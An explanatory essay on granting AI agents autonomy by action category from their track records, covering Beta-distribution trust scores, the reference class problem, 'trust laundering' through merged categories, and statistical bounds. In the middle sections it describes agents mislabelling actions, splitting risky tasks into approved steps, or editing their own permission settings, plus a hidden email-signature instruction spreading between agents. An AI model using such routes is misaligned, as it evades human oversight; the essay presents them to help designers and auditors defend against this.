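# Action categories and trust laundering in AI permissions based on track records

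## How a track record becomes a permission

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as answering support tickets, filing expenses, editing code, or sending email. Whoever runs an agent must decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. One way to decide is to use the agent's track record. At first, the agent drafts actions for a person to approve, and the system logs what happens to each draft. When the log for some kind of action looks good enough, the agent starts taking actions of that kind without asking.

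An agent's *track record* is a log of the outcomes of its past actions, each marked as a success or a failure. An *action category* is a named group of actions that share one permission and whose outcomes the system counts together. A *permission* is how much freedom the agent has in a category, from drafting only to acting without approval. A *promotion* is an increase in permission based on the track record.

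People build such systems because asking users to approve every action works badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Dropping the prompts altogether is also a design choice, and an agent being good at its work does not require it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can keep a capable agent under close supervision, or let a weak one run alone on simple, well-scoped tasks.

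By late 2026, several proposals tied autonomy to a skill or a class of task rather than to the agent as a whole, including Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), Larsen and Moghaddam's *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), *Soei* (2026) and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). In practice, people granted autonomy more cautiously. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts tools into read, write and delete but leaves the rules to administrators. The science platform in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) has not moved any class of action to full autonomy. According to AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, most teams still choose between full access and read-only.

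### Schachter's system

Ken Schachter's *Earned Autonomy* describes a working system of this kind in unusual detail. Schachter, a game developer, built it to run his own studio's operations. He announced it in February 2026 in a post signed ken_neth, *An "earned autonomy" architecture for AI agents using Subjective Logic*, without releasing code. He is reporting on his own tool and has no comparison group, but he publishes his numbers, so anyone can rework them.

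The system keeps a Beta distribution for each pair of agent and category. The distribution describes how plausible each value of p is, where p is the agent's fixed but unknown probability of succeeding at a task. Before the agent has done anything, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, so a graph of plausibility against p is a flat line. Each success multiplies the height of the graph at each point by p, which makes high values more plausible. Each failure multiplies it by 1 − p. After s successes and f failures, the graph has the shape p^s × (1 − p)^f, rescaled so that the area under it is 1. This curve is the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), where α = s + 1 and β = f + 1, so the flat line at the start is Beta(1, 1). The average of the curve, α/(α + β), is the best single guess at the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and Schachter uses it as the trust score.

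For example, two successes and one failure give Beta(3, 2) and a trust score of 0.60. With so little evidence, the curve is very wide, and there is a 31% chance that the agent fails more often than it succeeds.

In Schachter's system, an approval adds 1 to α but a dismissal adds 2 to β, because he considers an agent that wrongly acts alone much worse than one that needlessly asks. He also found that counting approvals alone let agents reach full autonomy on drafts he was rewriting before he approved them, so the system now measures how much of the text the user changed. An untouched draft adds 1 to α, a draft with 1–15% of its text changed adds 0.7, and one with 16–40% changed adds 0.3. A draft with 41–70% changed adds nothing, and anything beyond that adds 0.5 to β. He calls this measure of edits the most useful single feature he built.

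A trust score alone hides how much evidence stands behind it. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both average 0.90, though the one rests on eight outcomes and the other on ninety-eight. Schachter therefore tracks uncertainty as a separate quantity. He takes the method from Subjective Logic, a formalism by Audun Jøsang that divides a Beta distribution into three shares adding up to 1:

- belief = (α − 1)/(α + β)
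- disbelief = (β − 1)/(α + β)
- uncertainty = 2/(α + β)

Uncertainty is 1 with no evidence, 0.20 for Beta(9, 1), and 0.02 for Beta(90, 10). The formula depends only on the amount of evidence, so any outcome recorded in the category lowers uncertainty, whatever kind of action produced it.

Trust and uncertainty together set the permission, on four levels.

| Level | Trust | Uncertainty | What the agent may do |
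|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Execute | at least 0.85 | at most 0.15 | Act at once; the user sees it in a morning briefing |
| Soft-Execute | at least 0.75 | at most 0.25 | Act after 10 to 20 minutes unless the user cancels |
| Draft | default | default | Prepare the action and wait for approval |
| Restricted | below 0.60 | below 0.40 | Observe and report only |

An agent falls to the bottom row only if it has both a poor score and a fair amount of evidence, and it then loses the right to propose anything. An agent with little evidence stays in Draft, under supervision. Promotion can be quick, since by these formulas six proposals approved without changes in a new category are enough for Soft-Execute, and twelve for Auto-Execute.

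Those thresholds set a ceiling, and a second gate can lower it for a particular action. Schachter calls its result the value of information:

VoI = stakes × (1 − trust) × uncertainty

*Stakes* means how much harm a failed action can do and how hard it is to undo. Schachter scores stakes from 0.1 to 1.0, multiplying a base figure for the action's category by factors for its circumstances: 1.5 for an outside audience, 0.7 for an internal one, 1.3 for a type of action the agent has never tried, and 0.5 for a pattern that has recurred at least three times with consistent approval. An action with a low score runs, while one with a high score goes to the user's inbox.

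Schachter works through some cases by multiplying stakes, one minus trust, and uncertainty. Routing a billing question to the finance team has stakes of 0.2, trust of 0.91 and uncertainty of 0.02. The product is 0.0004, so the agent acts at once. A reply to a publisher has stakes of 0.9, trust of 0.67 and uncertainty of 0.17. The product is 0.050, so the reply waits as a draft. Six months and eighty replies later, trust has risen to 0.91 and uncertainty has fallen to 0.04. The product is now 0.003, which puts the same kind of reply in Soft-Execute. This is odd, because Schachter writes elsewhere in the article that publisher-facing messages never use Soft-Execute. He also gives no numerical cut-offs for the second gate, so readers can only estimate them from these cases.

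Records also decay once a category has gone a week without an update. The system then multiplies α and β by 0.95 each day, with a minimum of 1 for each. A record of Beta(85, 8) would drop out of Auto-Execute after a little over six idle weeks. Schachter credits this decay with catching a model update that made one agent's publisher emails worse, and says the agent fell from Auto-Execute to Draft within two weeks. As he describes the rule, though, it applies only to idle categories. If the agent was still writing those emails, the edits and dismissals must have caused the drop.

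### One log, sorted two ways

Schachter gives a sample trust table with four categories. The table below adds the uncertainty and permission calculated from his formulas, and a last row that puts everything in a single category.

| Category | Record | Trust | Uncertainty | Permission by the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support triage | Beta(85, 8) | 0.91 | 0.02 | Auto-Execute |
| Expense reports | Beta(48, 2) | 0.96 | 0.04 | Auto-Execute |
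| Publisher emails | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.17 | Draft |
| Project scoping | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.40 | Draft |
| All four pooled | Beta(141, 13) | 0.92 | 0.01 | Auto-Execute |

Project scoping, considered on its own, is exactly at the boundary of Restricted. Its trust of 0.60 and uncertainty of 0.40 equal the thresholds but are not below them, so the agent may still draft. With one more dismissal, the record would become Beta(3, 4) and the agent would lose that permission.

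Pooling the records means adding the four α values, which gives 144, and the four β values, which gives 16. Each category started with α and β at 1 before any evidence, and a single category should have only one such pair, so each total drops by 3. The result is Beta(141, 13), and under that record the agent may scope projects without approval. The system has only grouped the same approvals and dismissals differently, and project scoping supplied about 2% of the evidence behind its new score.

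The second gate is weak protection against this because two of its three factors come from the same record, and the third, stakes, can't make up for them. Combined, the formulas give stakes × 2β/(α + β)². Even at the maximum stakes of 1.0, project scoping scores 0.16 on its own record but 0.0011 on the pooled one, a drop by a factor of about 146. That is below the 0.003 at which Schachter's example went out after a delay, so the user would get at most a few minutes to cancel.

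This calculation uses published numbers and doesn't describe an actual incident, but Schachter encountered the problem in his early prototypes. They kept one score per agent, and an agent with a good record on routine tasks would go on to execute new and risky ones in the same domain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a system whose hundreds of clean server restarts establish nothing about whether it can safely replace a set of credentials. It also notes that a combined rate can hold steady while the rates within it move in opposite directions. Some current designs still combine different kinds of actions in one score. AWS describes a pattern that scores each agent on its last fifty actions and grants full access at the top tier. A separate safety score can demote the agent at once, and outside policies can block particular tools, but the published scoring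 doesn't require any of those fifty actions to be of the dangerous kind.

Users do not seem to trust an agent equally for every task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who tried the same agent on several tasks gave it an average trust rating of 3.95 for a recommendation and 3.10 for drafting an email. Their wish to approve the action first differed much more, rising from 2.50 for the recommendation, which they could ignore, to 4.65 for the email, which they could not take back.

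The problem starts with the Beta distribution's assumption that one fixed probability lies behind all the outcomes. To use the formula, someone must first decide which past cases are similar enough to the new one to count. These cases form the *reference class*, and their success rate is used to judge the new case. Any action belongs to many such classes, and philosophers of probability have argued for more than a century about how to choose among them. In a permission system, the action category is the reference class, so whoever draws up the list of categories makes that choice, even if they don't realize it.

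*Merging* combines categories so that one takes on another's record, as in the pooled row above. *Splitting* divides a category, or a single action, so that failures or stakes count separately. Schachter's publisher emails have seven successes and three failures. If all three failures came from first contacts with new prospects, a separate category for returning publishers would be at Beta(8, 1), with trust of 0.89 and uncertainty of 0.22, which meets the thresholds for Soft-Execute. The split might be sensible, since old and new correspondents do differ, but someone might also have chosen it after seeing which emails failed.

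*Borrowing* is a middle course between pooling all evidence and sharing none: evidence from one category counts towards another at a reduced weight. Schachter allows no borrowing, so a new category starts from Beta(1, 1) however well the agent does elsewhere. This is safe but discards information, since an agent that gets expense reports right has presumably shown some care with figures. Full pooling errs much further in the other direction, because it treats a correctly routed ticket as equal to a scoped project when judging whether the agent can scope projects.

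*Trust laundering* means gaining a permission by changing which actions are counted together, without new evidence about the action the permission covers. Security writers use the phrase differently, for passing hostile content through an AI system that people or other programs trust. The security company Aviatrix applies it to a model that takes in an attacker's text and repeats it as its own advice. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), the hostile content is an instruction hidden in an email signature, which one agent decodes and other agents then treat as ordinary output. Such an attack can succeed without any change to the action categories.

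### Mistakes, operators and agents

The definition of trust laundering doesn't depend on motive. An agent allowed to scope projects because of its record at routing tickets is equally unproven at scoping whether someone arranged this or nobody thought about it. The remedies differ, though, so an auditor needs to know who helped sort the actions into categories.

Overly broad action categories are often created without any ill intent. A designer lists "publisher emails" as a category because that is how the studio talks about its work, but the label covers both a one-line reply to an old partner and a first approach to a new one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) treats how finely actions are classified as the main design variable in any approval gate, since categories that are too coarse block safe actions and categories that are too fine make the classifier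 a burden to maintain. That holds for gates with fixed rules. When permissions come from track records, coarse categories can also create the more dangerous problem of letting risky actions through, because the many routine actions in a category build up a score that also counts toward permission for the few risky ones.

An operator or vendor may also choose action categories that let the agent qualify for permission, because approval prompts are tiresome and frequent prompts make a product look less capable. This is an inference from incentives; Schachter reports no such case. In the simplest version, which needs no statistics, one approval covers all future operations of a given type, with no limit on their parameters. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against this because it removes human oversight from the whole class, and recommends tying each standing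 approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. gomission.ai's *Trust Graduation Protocol* goes further and asks implementers never to merge drafting, sending, posting, deleting, booking and paying. It also requires the user's explicit decision for an external email however good the agent's record is, so a laundered record could not get one sent without that decision.

An agent can affect how its actions are sorted if the system relies on the agent's own description of them. It could present a project plan as a status update, or split a risky task into small steps that each fall in a category where it can already act without approval. Schachter's system has a partial defence against such splitting: if any step in a declared chain of actions needs approval, the whole chain goes to the user. Mislabelling doesn't require an intent to deceive. If a model's training rewarded it for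 finishing quickly, it could drift towards labels that involve no waiting, though that too is inference. Outsiders can push the classification in the same direction, which is why AWS advises against leaving risk classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request under evaluation; deterministic rules should determine the final classification.

An agent could also gain permissions by editing its own settings. The agents in *PegasusAI Studio* may change files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because an unapproved write there could alter the agent's own permissions. Weber and Taneja likewise rule that an agent cannot promote itself. Such a rule achieves little if the agent still chooses which category its next action belongs to. A mislabelled action does less damage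 when the permission comes as a *capability*, which in computer security means an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. A token for reading one calendar gives the agent no access to the company's bank account, however the agent labels the payment.

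## Choosing which actions count as the same kind

### The reference class problem

In 1866 the English logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. A philosopher of medicine, writing on a University of Kent blog, gives the example of estimating the chance that a house will burn down next year. The owner could look up the rate for all British houses, for brick houses, or for brick houses in London with blue front doors, and each rate may be different. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference class problem.

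A designer of action categories faces the same difficulty. Suppose Schachter's agent drafts an email promising a delivery date to a publisher the studio has known for years. The draft belongs to at least three groups, which are emails to publishers, messages to known contacts and messages that make a commitment. If the logged success rates for those groups were 70%, 95% and 50%, the agent's permission to send the email would depend on which group the designer had chosen as a category.

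The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced a now-standard puzzle about this choice in 1977, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a later version by Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only 10 paid. The crowd included 10 Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred, who was there, is both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 0.99 based on the whole crowd, 0.1 based on the scouts and 0.33 based on the Canadians. Nobody can look up the rate for Canadian scouts, because Alfred is the only one.

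The counts in this version contain a small slip, because they imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer must have been both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. With eleven payers, the deduction fails and the conflict returns, with 0.989 in place of 0.99. The slip is useful to designers because it shows that counting the overlap between two classes can sometimes settle a case that their separate rates cannot.

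Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, proposed using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled." His rule doesn't help with Alfred, because scouts and Canadians overlap without either group containing the other. It also doesn't specify how much evidence makes statistics reliable. The designer of a permission system decides that by setting a threshold, and a lower threshold lets narrower categories qualify. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that nobody should narrow a class by an attribute that makes no difference to the outcome. Dividing publisher emails by day of the week, for example, would leave less evidence in each category and probably wouldn't improve predictions.

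In the 1970s, Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter requirement, that a reference class be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the probability of the outcome. Roth and Tolbert object that this condition covers every possible division, so no finite amount of data can verify it. Even twenty logged actions can be divided into two groups in more than half a million ways, and one of those ways separates all the failures from all the successes. Any log that contains both will therefore look uneven if every division is allowed. If only some divisions are allowed, someone has to decide which. An auditor can show that a category is too broad by finding a subgroup that keeps failing more often in new data, but can support a category only by reporting that the divisions tried so far made no difference.

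People use categories even when they know the members differ. The Kent post cites British guidance from 2011 that recommended different first treatments for high blood pressure depending on a patient's age and ethnic background. Patients who share either attribute still differ from one another, but doctors needed a rule they could apply.

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects not only frequentism, the view that a probability is simply a frequency in some class, but also versions of the other main theories of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. The theories that escape it, he argued, leave unclear why anyone should act on a probability at all. Hájek thinks part of the difficulty disappears once every probability is conditional. The probability that Alfred paid given that he is a scout can then differ from the probability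 given that he is Canadian without contradiction, but this doesn't settle which one to act on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection to a proposal that doctors treat probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief.

### Letting the data choose

The reference class problem is harder in court because each side wants a particular answer. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to estimate her ordinary risk from women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the defendant prefers a comparison with smokers or women who take hormone supplements. If the court used everything known about her, she would be the only person in the class and there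 would be no statistics to use.

Cheng doubts that a jury's common sense can settle this. Both sides know that jurors would reject an absurd class, so they offer only plausible ones, and common sense is little help in choosing between those. Similarly, an operator who wants an agent promoted could avoid an absurd category like "support tickets and bank transfers" and propose "customer communications", which sounds natural but could cover both sending a link to a help page and promising a refund.

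His solution comes from the statistics of model selection. When someone fits a curve to scattered points, a straight line may miss a real bend, while a very flexible curve follows accidents in the data and predicts new points badly. Cheng argues that an overly broad class errs like the straight line and an overly narrow one like the flexible curve. Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity, and the main one in his full essay is Akaike's Information Criterion:

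AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower score is better. If the model is a list of action categories, each with its own success rate, every category adds 2 to the score, so adding one improves the score only if the better fit to the log lowers it by more than 2.

Schachter's sample records can serve as a test. If each point above the starting Beta(1, 1) counts as one outcome, support triage has 84 successes and 7 failures, expense reports have 47 and 1, publisher emails have 7 and 3, and project scoping has 2 and 1. The table below gives the scores for four ways of grouping these records.

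| Grouping | Number of categories | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Project scoping joined with publisher emails | 3 | 81.1 |
| Project scoping joined with support triage | 3 | 82.7 |
| All four separate | 4 | 83.1 |
| All four pooled | 1 | 86.0 |

The criterion correctly rejects the full pool. But it scores joining project scoping with support triage slightly higher than keeping all four apart, because three outcomes are too few to offset the penalty for a separate success rate. The joined record would be Beta(87, 9), with trust of 0.91 and uncertainty of 0.02, and the agent could scope projects without approval.

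Half a point is close to a tie, but the result reflects a mismatch between Akaike's formula and what a permission system needs. The formula is designed to predict well on average, and three project plans hardly affect the average, so when evidence is thin it favours merging unless the data show a difference. A permission system should keep kinds of action separate unless the data show they are alike, because the danger comes from actions nobody has yet seen the agent do.

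Joining project scoping with publisher emails scores best in the table. The combined record would be Beta(10, 5), which leaves the agent in Draft, so an operator hoping for a promotion would have no reason to suggest it. Cheng admits that his method can only pick the better of two proposed classes, not find the best one. He considers this enough for a court, where an opponent supplies the rival proposal. A permission system usually has no opponent, so its auditor has to think of the rival groupings. The formula also has no penalty for trying groupings and dropping them after looking at the failures.

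In his reply to Cheng, Franklin argues that the right class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. A feature is relevant if it carries information about the outcome, as the number of bathrooms does about the price of a house. People can learn which features are relevant from correlations in the data or from prior knowledge, and Franklin wants expert committees or cross-examination to test claims of prior knowledge. He gives the example of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler caught at a New York airport. The court had to estimate how much heroin Shonubi had carried on seven earlier trips, and it used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on a bridge, but prior knowledge was enough to rule out other toll collectors as the comparison.

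New action categories have little data, so a designer has to rely mostly on prior knowledge to decide which actions belong together. For example, the designer may know that contacting a publisher for the first time depends on research about a stranger, while replying depends mostly on the earlier correspondence.

Franklin concedes that one case remains unsolved. Suppose 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. No accepted method combines the two rates to estimate how likely a Texan philosopher is to be a millionaire. A court must still decide, but a permission system can leave the action in Draft. A reviewer then has to spend some time on it, and each review adds an outcome to the narrow class that lacked them.

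### Many predictions and single ones

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem becomes less serious when someone makes many predictions. They worry that two models might match the evidence equally well but disagree about a large share of cases, making the choice between them arbitrary. They show that this disagreement can be used to correct at least one of the models.

The argument relies on *multicalibration*, a method that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group on a list, its average prediction matches the rate at which the outcome occurs, within a small tolerance. The groups can overlap. An agent's predicted success rate would have to match the log for each of publisher emails, messages to known contacts and messages that make commitments. With enough data, a designer can always build such a model by finding a group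 where the average prediction is off by more than the tolerance, shifting that group's predictions by the size of the error, and repeating. Each correction lowers the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

A designer who wants good predictions therefore doesn't have to choose a single reference class. But even a multicalibrated model can be badly wrong about an individual. In the rodeo with eleven payers, one model could assign Alfred a probability of 1 of not having paid, and assign 0 to each of the other nine scouts and the other two Canadians. Another could assign 0 to Alfred, 1/9 to each of the other scouts and 1/2 to each of the other Canadians. With suitable predictions for the rest of the crowd, both models would match the nonpayment rates for scouts, for Canadians and for everyone, even though their predictions for Alfred are opposite.

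Roth and Tolbert describe a procedure for reconciling two models whose predictions differ by more than a set tolerance in enough cases. It splits those cases by which model's prediction is higher, then compares the larger group with the actual outcomes. Suppose two models of an agent differ on emails with attachments, which make up a tenth of the agent's actions. The first model's predictions are always higher and average 0.9, while the second's average 0.6. Because the averages are 0.3 apart, at least one must be wrong by 0.15 or more, whatever the true rate is. If the log shows a rate of 0.7, the first model's average is too high by 0.2. Lowering its predictions for these emails by that amount reduces its average squared error across all actions by 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.004. The procedure then repeats until the models differ by more than the tolerance in too few cases to continue.

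Roth and Tolbert estimate that bringing two fairly accurate models' predictions within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. That is reasonable for an insurer or a hospital system, but Schachter's sample table contains only about 150 outcomes.

Rare actions can fall entirely within the remaining 5%. Project scoping makes up only about 2% of Schachter's log, so two models could give opposite answers about it and still meet the guarantee. The two rodeo models differ noticeably on only 12 people in 1,000, too few to start the procedure. By the same formula, tightening the tolerance from 5% to 1% would take about 9.5 million data points. The squared error also gives a ruinous project plan the same weight as a misrouted ticket. For a rare, serious action, the designer again faces the problem of the single case, which Roth and Tolbert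 say data alone can't resolve.

Auditors could still look for where two models disagree by sorting the same log under two reasonable lists of categories and noting every action whose permission changes. In Schachter's table, comparing separate records with the full pool would pick out publisher emails and project scoping, which a person could then review more closely.

### When two actions can share a category

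Since statistics can't settle the rare cases, the designer needs reasons for treating two actions as the same kind. The arguments above suggest that two actions should share a category only if they are likely to fail from the same causes, their failures would do similar harm, and the system checks their success in the same way. These criteria are an inference from the literature, and no one appears to have tested them on agents.

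The causes of failure matter most for prediction. One way to compare the causes for two actions is to imagine that the agent has just failed at one and ask how much this should lower expectations for the other. An agent that misroutes a ticket because it confused two departments may well misroute the next one, but the mistake is little evidence of whether its project estimates are realistic. Whether two actions use the same software tool is a poor guide, since an agent can send both a one-line acknowledgement and a contract offer through the same email function. It helps to write down the expected causes before looking at the outcomes. If one cause later appears in the log for only part of a category, that part probably belongs in its own category.

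Stakes are harder to justify as a criterion, because the harm a failure would do doesn't affect how likely it is. An agent might be equally reliable at issuing refunds of $20 and $20,000. But each category carries one permission, so every action in it has to meet the same standard of evidence. If 1% of refunds are mistaken and the money is lost each time, the average loss is 20 cents per small refund and $200 per large one, and someone could sensibly accept the first risk but not the second. A system could also keep one record for all refunds and set separate permissions by amount, so that every refund counts as evidence but larger ones can be held to a stricter standard.

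The last criterion concerns what counts as success in the log. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system for online markets where AI agents compete for software work. In its invented example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, as measured by automated tests. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with an 88% success rate, but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate as judged by experts. A client then needs an audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. A single score would rank the first agent higher because it has the longer record and the higher success rate.

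Their design gives each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of work and weights each result by the strength of the check behind it. Expert review that actively tries to break the work ranks above automated tests, which rank above a program that scans code without running it. The first agent's debugging record therefore doesn't count towards the audit. Even if it had passed ten audits checked by automated scanners, those would count for less than the second agent's thirty. An expert may find flaws beyond the known ones that a scanner can rule out.

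If each failure counts as a dismissal, the first agent's debugging record gives it a trust score of 0.851, just enough for Auto-Execute under Schachter's thresholds. A system that pooled debugging with audits would let that agent run the $10 million audit alone. With a separate category for expert-checked audits, the first agent has no record, and the second has a trust score of 0.73. Both would stay in Draft, which seems right for a job of that size.

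Chishti and colleagues treat success in one field as no indicator of success in another, which goes rather far. Skill at debugging presumably helps in an audit, and borrowing evidence across fields would take account of that. They also leave open how finely to divide the types of work, so a "security audit" could mean checking a login page or a bank's payment system. Online sellers and US regulators have similarly argued over when a "substantially different product" should lose the reviews of an earlier one.

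The table below applies the criteria to four pairs of actions.

| Pair of actions | Causes of failure | Stakes | Check on success | Share a category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing a billing question and routing a technical question | Mostly the same | Similar | Same: the receiving team keeps or returns the ticket | Yes |
| Replying to an old publisher and approaching a new one | Partly the same | Often higher for the new one | Same: how much the user edits the draft | Probably not |
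| Restarting a server and replacing its credentials | Different | Much higher for credentials | Partly the same: whether the service still works | No |
| Debugging and auditing security | Partly the same | Often higher for the audit | Different: automated tests or expert review | No |

Applying all three criteria strictly produces many small categories with little evidence in each, so the agent spends longer under supervision. A designer who finds this too slow should use borrowing rather than loosen the criteria.

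### How aviation defines a class

Aviation regulators have written down a reference class and the permissions that depend on it. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over an ocean, it has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. The Federal Register (2007), the US government's journal of official notices, describes the special rules, called ETOPS (extended operations), for twin-engine routes that include a point more than 60 minutes' flying time from a suitable airport. An approval sets the longest diversion an aircraft may have to make, such as 120 or 180 minutes.

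The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 25*, in force as of September 2026, uses the airplane-engine combination as the reference class. A manufacturer relying on service experience must normally show that the combination has accumulated 250,000 engine-hours worldwide. Its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over the past twelve months, must also be low enough for the diversion time the manufacturer wants. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve exceptions.

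After approval, each airline must monitor its own engines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* sets shutdown rates above which an airline must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors and report to the FAA within 30 days. The table gives both sets of rates but omits a special provision for the North Pacific.

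| Longest diversion | Highest worldwide rate for approval, per 1,000 engine-hours | The same rate as one shutdown in | Airline's rate that triggers a review, per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours | above 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours | above 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours | above 0.02 |

The class fits the criteria fairly well. An engine's fuel supply and controls depend partly on the aircraft around it, so the same engine may fail for different reasons on another model. A shutdown is also a definite event, so airlines can all count it the same way. The regulation accounts for stakes by keeping a single record and requiring a lower failure rate for longer diversions, much like one refund record with separate permissions by amount.

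Before an airframe-engine combination is first approved for routes far from airports, its airliners build up their hours on routes closer to them. The record therefore comes from easier flights than the ones it will help to permit. The manufacturer must also conduct a test flight with one engine inoperative and other serious failures, which provides direct evidence about a situation the ordinary record leaves out. It must also investigate the causes of past shutdowns and, in most cases, show that it has corrected them. If the record were the only requirement, the approval would look like trust laundering.

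The regulation lets the FAA accept fewer than 250,000 hours if there is experience from another airplane, but the candidate airplane must still supply a significant part of the total. Approval of the design doesn't authorise any particular airline to fly these routes. *Appendix P to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the airline to show that it can achieve and maintain the required reliability with that combination.

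Manufacturers can also seek approval for a new aircraft with no service record. They must run an extensive programme of engine tests and demonstration flights, including diversions of the maximum length. Experience with other aircraft can support part of the case, but the manufacturer must also review the relevant problems on its earlier models and identify what it has done to prevent them on the new one. When an agent moves into a new action category, a designer could similarly ask for a list of its past failures that could happen again there, with the safeguard against each.

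## Counting evidence and sharing it between categories

### How many clean runs a category needs

Each narrow category must collect its own evidence, which takes a long time even for an agent that never fails.

Suppose an agent has done something n times without a failure. If its true failure rate were π, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − π)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance equal to a small number α, such as 0.05, and solve for π:

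highest plausible failure rate = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 0.05, any failure rate above the bound would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. When n is above 30, the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons, some of whom claimed series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but a rate of 2% is still plausible.

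The table below gives the number of clean runs an agent needs at 95% confidence.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean runs in one category | Clean runs in 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

In Schachter's system, twelve drafts approved without changes are enough for Auto-Execute, but at 95% confidence they rule out only failure rates above 22%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 replies without a failure. The agent in his example wrote eighty replies to publishers in six months, so it would need about 22 months to write 299. One failure among them would raise the number needed to 473.

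A designer who wants to be 95% confident about all twenty categories at once needs even more clean runs. If every category failed 1% of the time, each would have about a 5% chance of 299 clean runs in a row, so on average one of the twenty would pass by luck. To keep the chance of any such pass below 5%, the designer needs 597 clean runs per category, or 11,940 in total.

The formula also assumes the runs are independent. An agent that correctly routes ten tickets about the same outage has arguably passed one test, not ten. If all its tickets came in related batches of ten, 299 clean runs would amount to about 30 trials, and the bound would be nearly 10% instead of 1%. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar overcount among agents that debate a question and then vote on the answer. It caps the combined influence of agents built on the same model, so that several copies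 giving the same answer don't count as separate sources.

### Borrowing from other categories

When a category has little evidence, the usual remedy is to borrow some from other categories. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. They also call it *shrinkage* because it pulls each category's estimate towards the group average.

A tutorial for Stan, a language for statistical modelling, illustrates pooling with 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. After 45 attempts each, the best player had a hit in 40% of his attempts and the worst in 16%. With no pooling, each player's estimate is his own hit rate. With complete pooling, every player's estimate is the group average of 27%. With partial pooling, each estimate falls between the player's own rate and the group average, and the more alike the players seem to be, the closer it is to the average.

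The tutorial also lists the averages for the rest of the season, which can be used to check the estimates. Using the early averages as estimates gives a total squared error of 0.086. Moving each one four-fifths of the way towards the group's average reduces that to 0.027. But shrinkage can reduce the total error while making individual estimates worse. Ellie Rodriguez hit 22% early in the season and 23% afterwards, but the shrunken estimate for him is 26%. In a permission system, the dangerous mistake is overrating a weak category, and a lower total error doesn't rule that out.

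AI evaluators have adopted partial pooling because test runs are expensive. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They note that one task on some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty and finds that models with partial pooling gave the most stable results on a benchmark for agents. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a method that resamples whole groups of results.

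Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, measured how much pooling can help. One of their targets was the chance that a model gets a task right many times in a row, which also matters to anyone about to let an agent act alone. A few trials give a poor direct estimate of this chance. For example, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 77% chance of succeeding in all of its first five trials. Its observed success rate would then be 100%, which implies a 100% chance of sixty successes in a row, when the real chance is about 5%.

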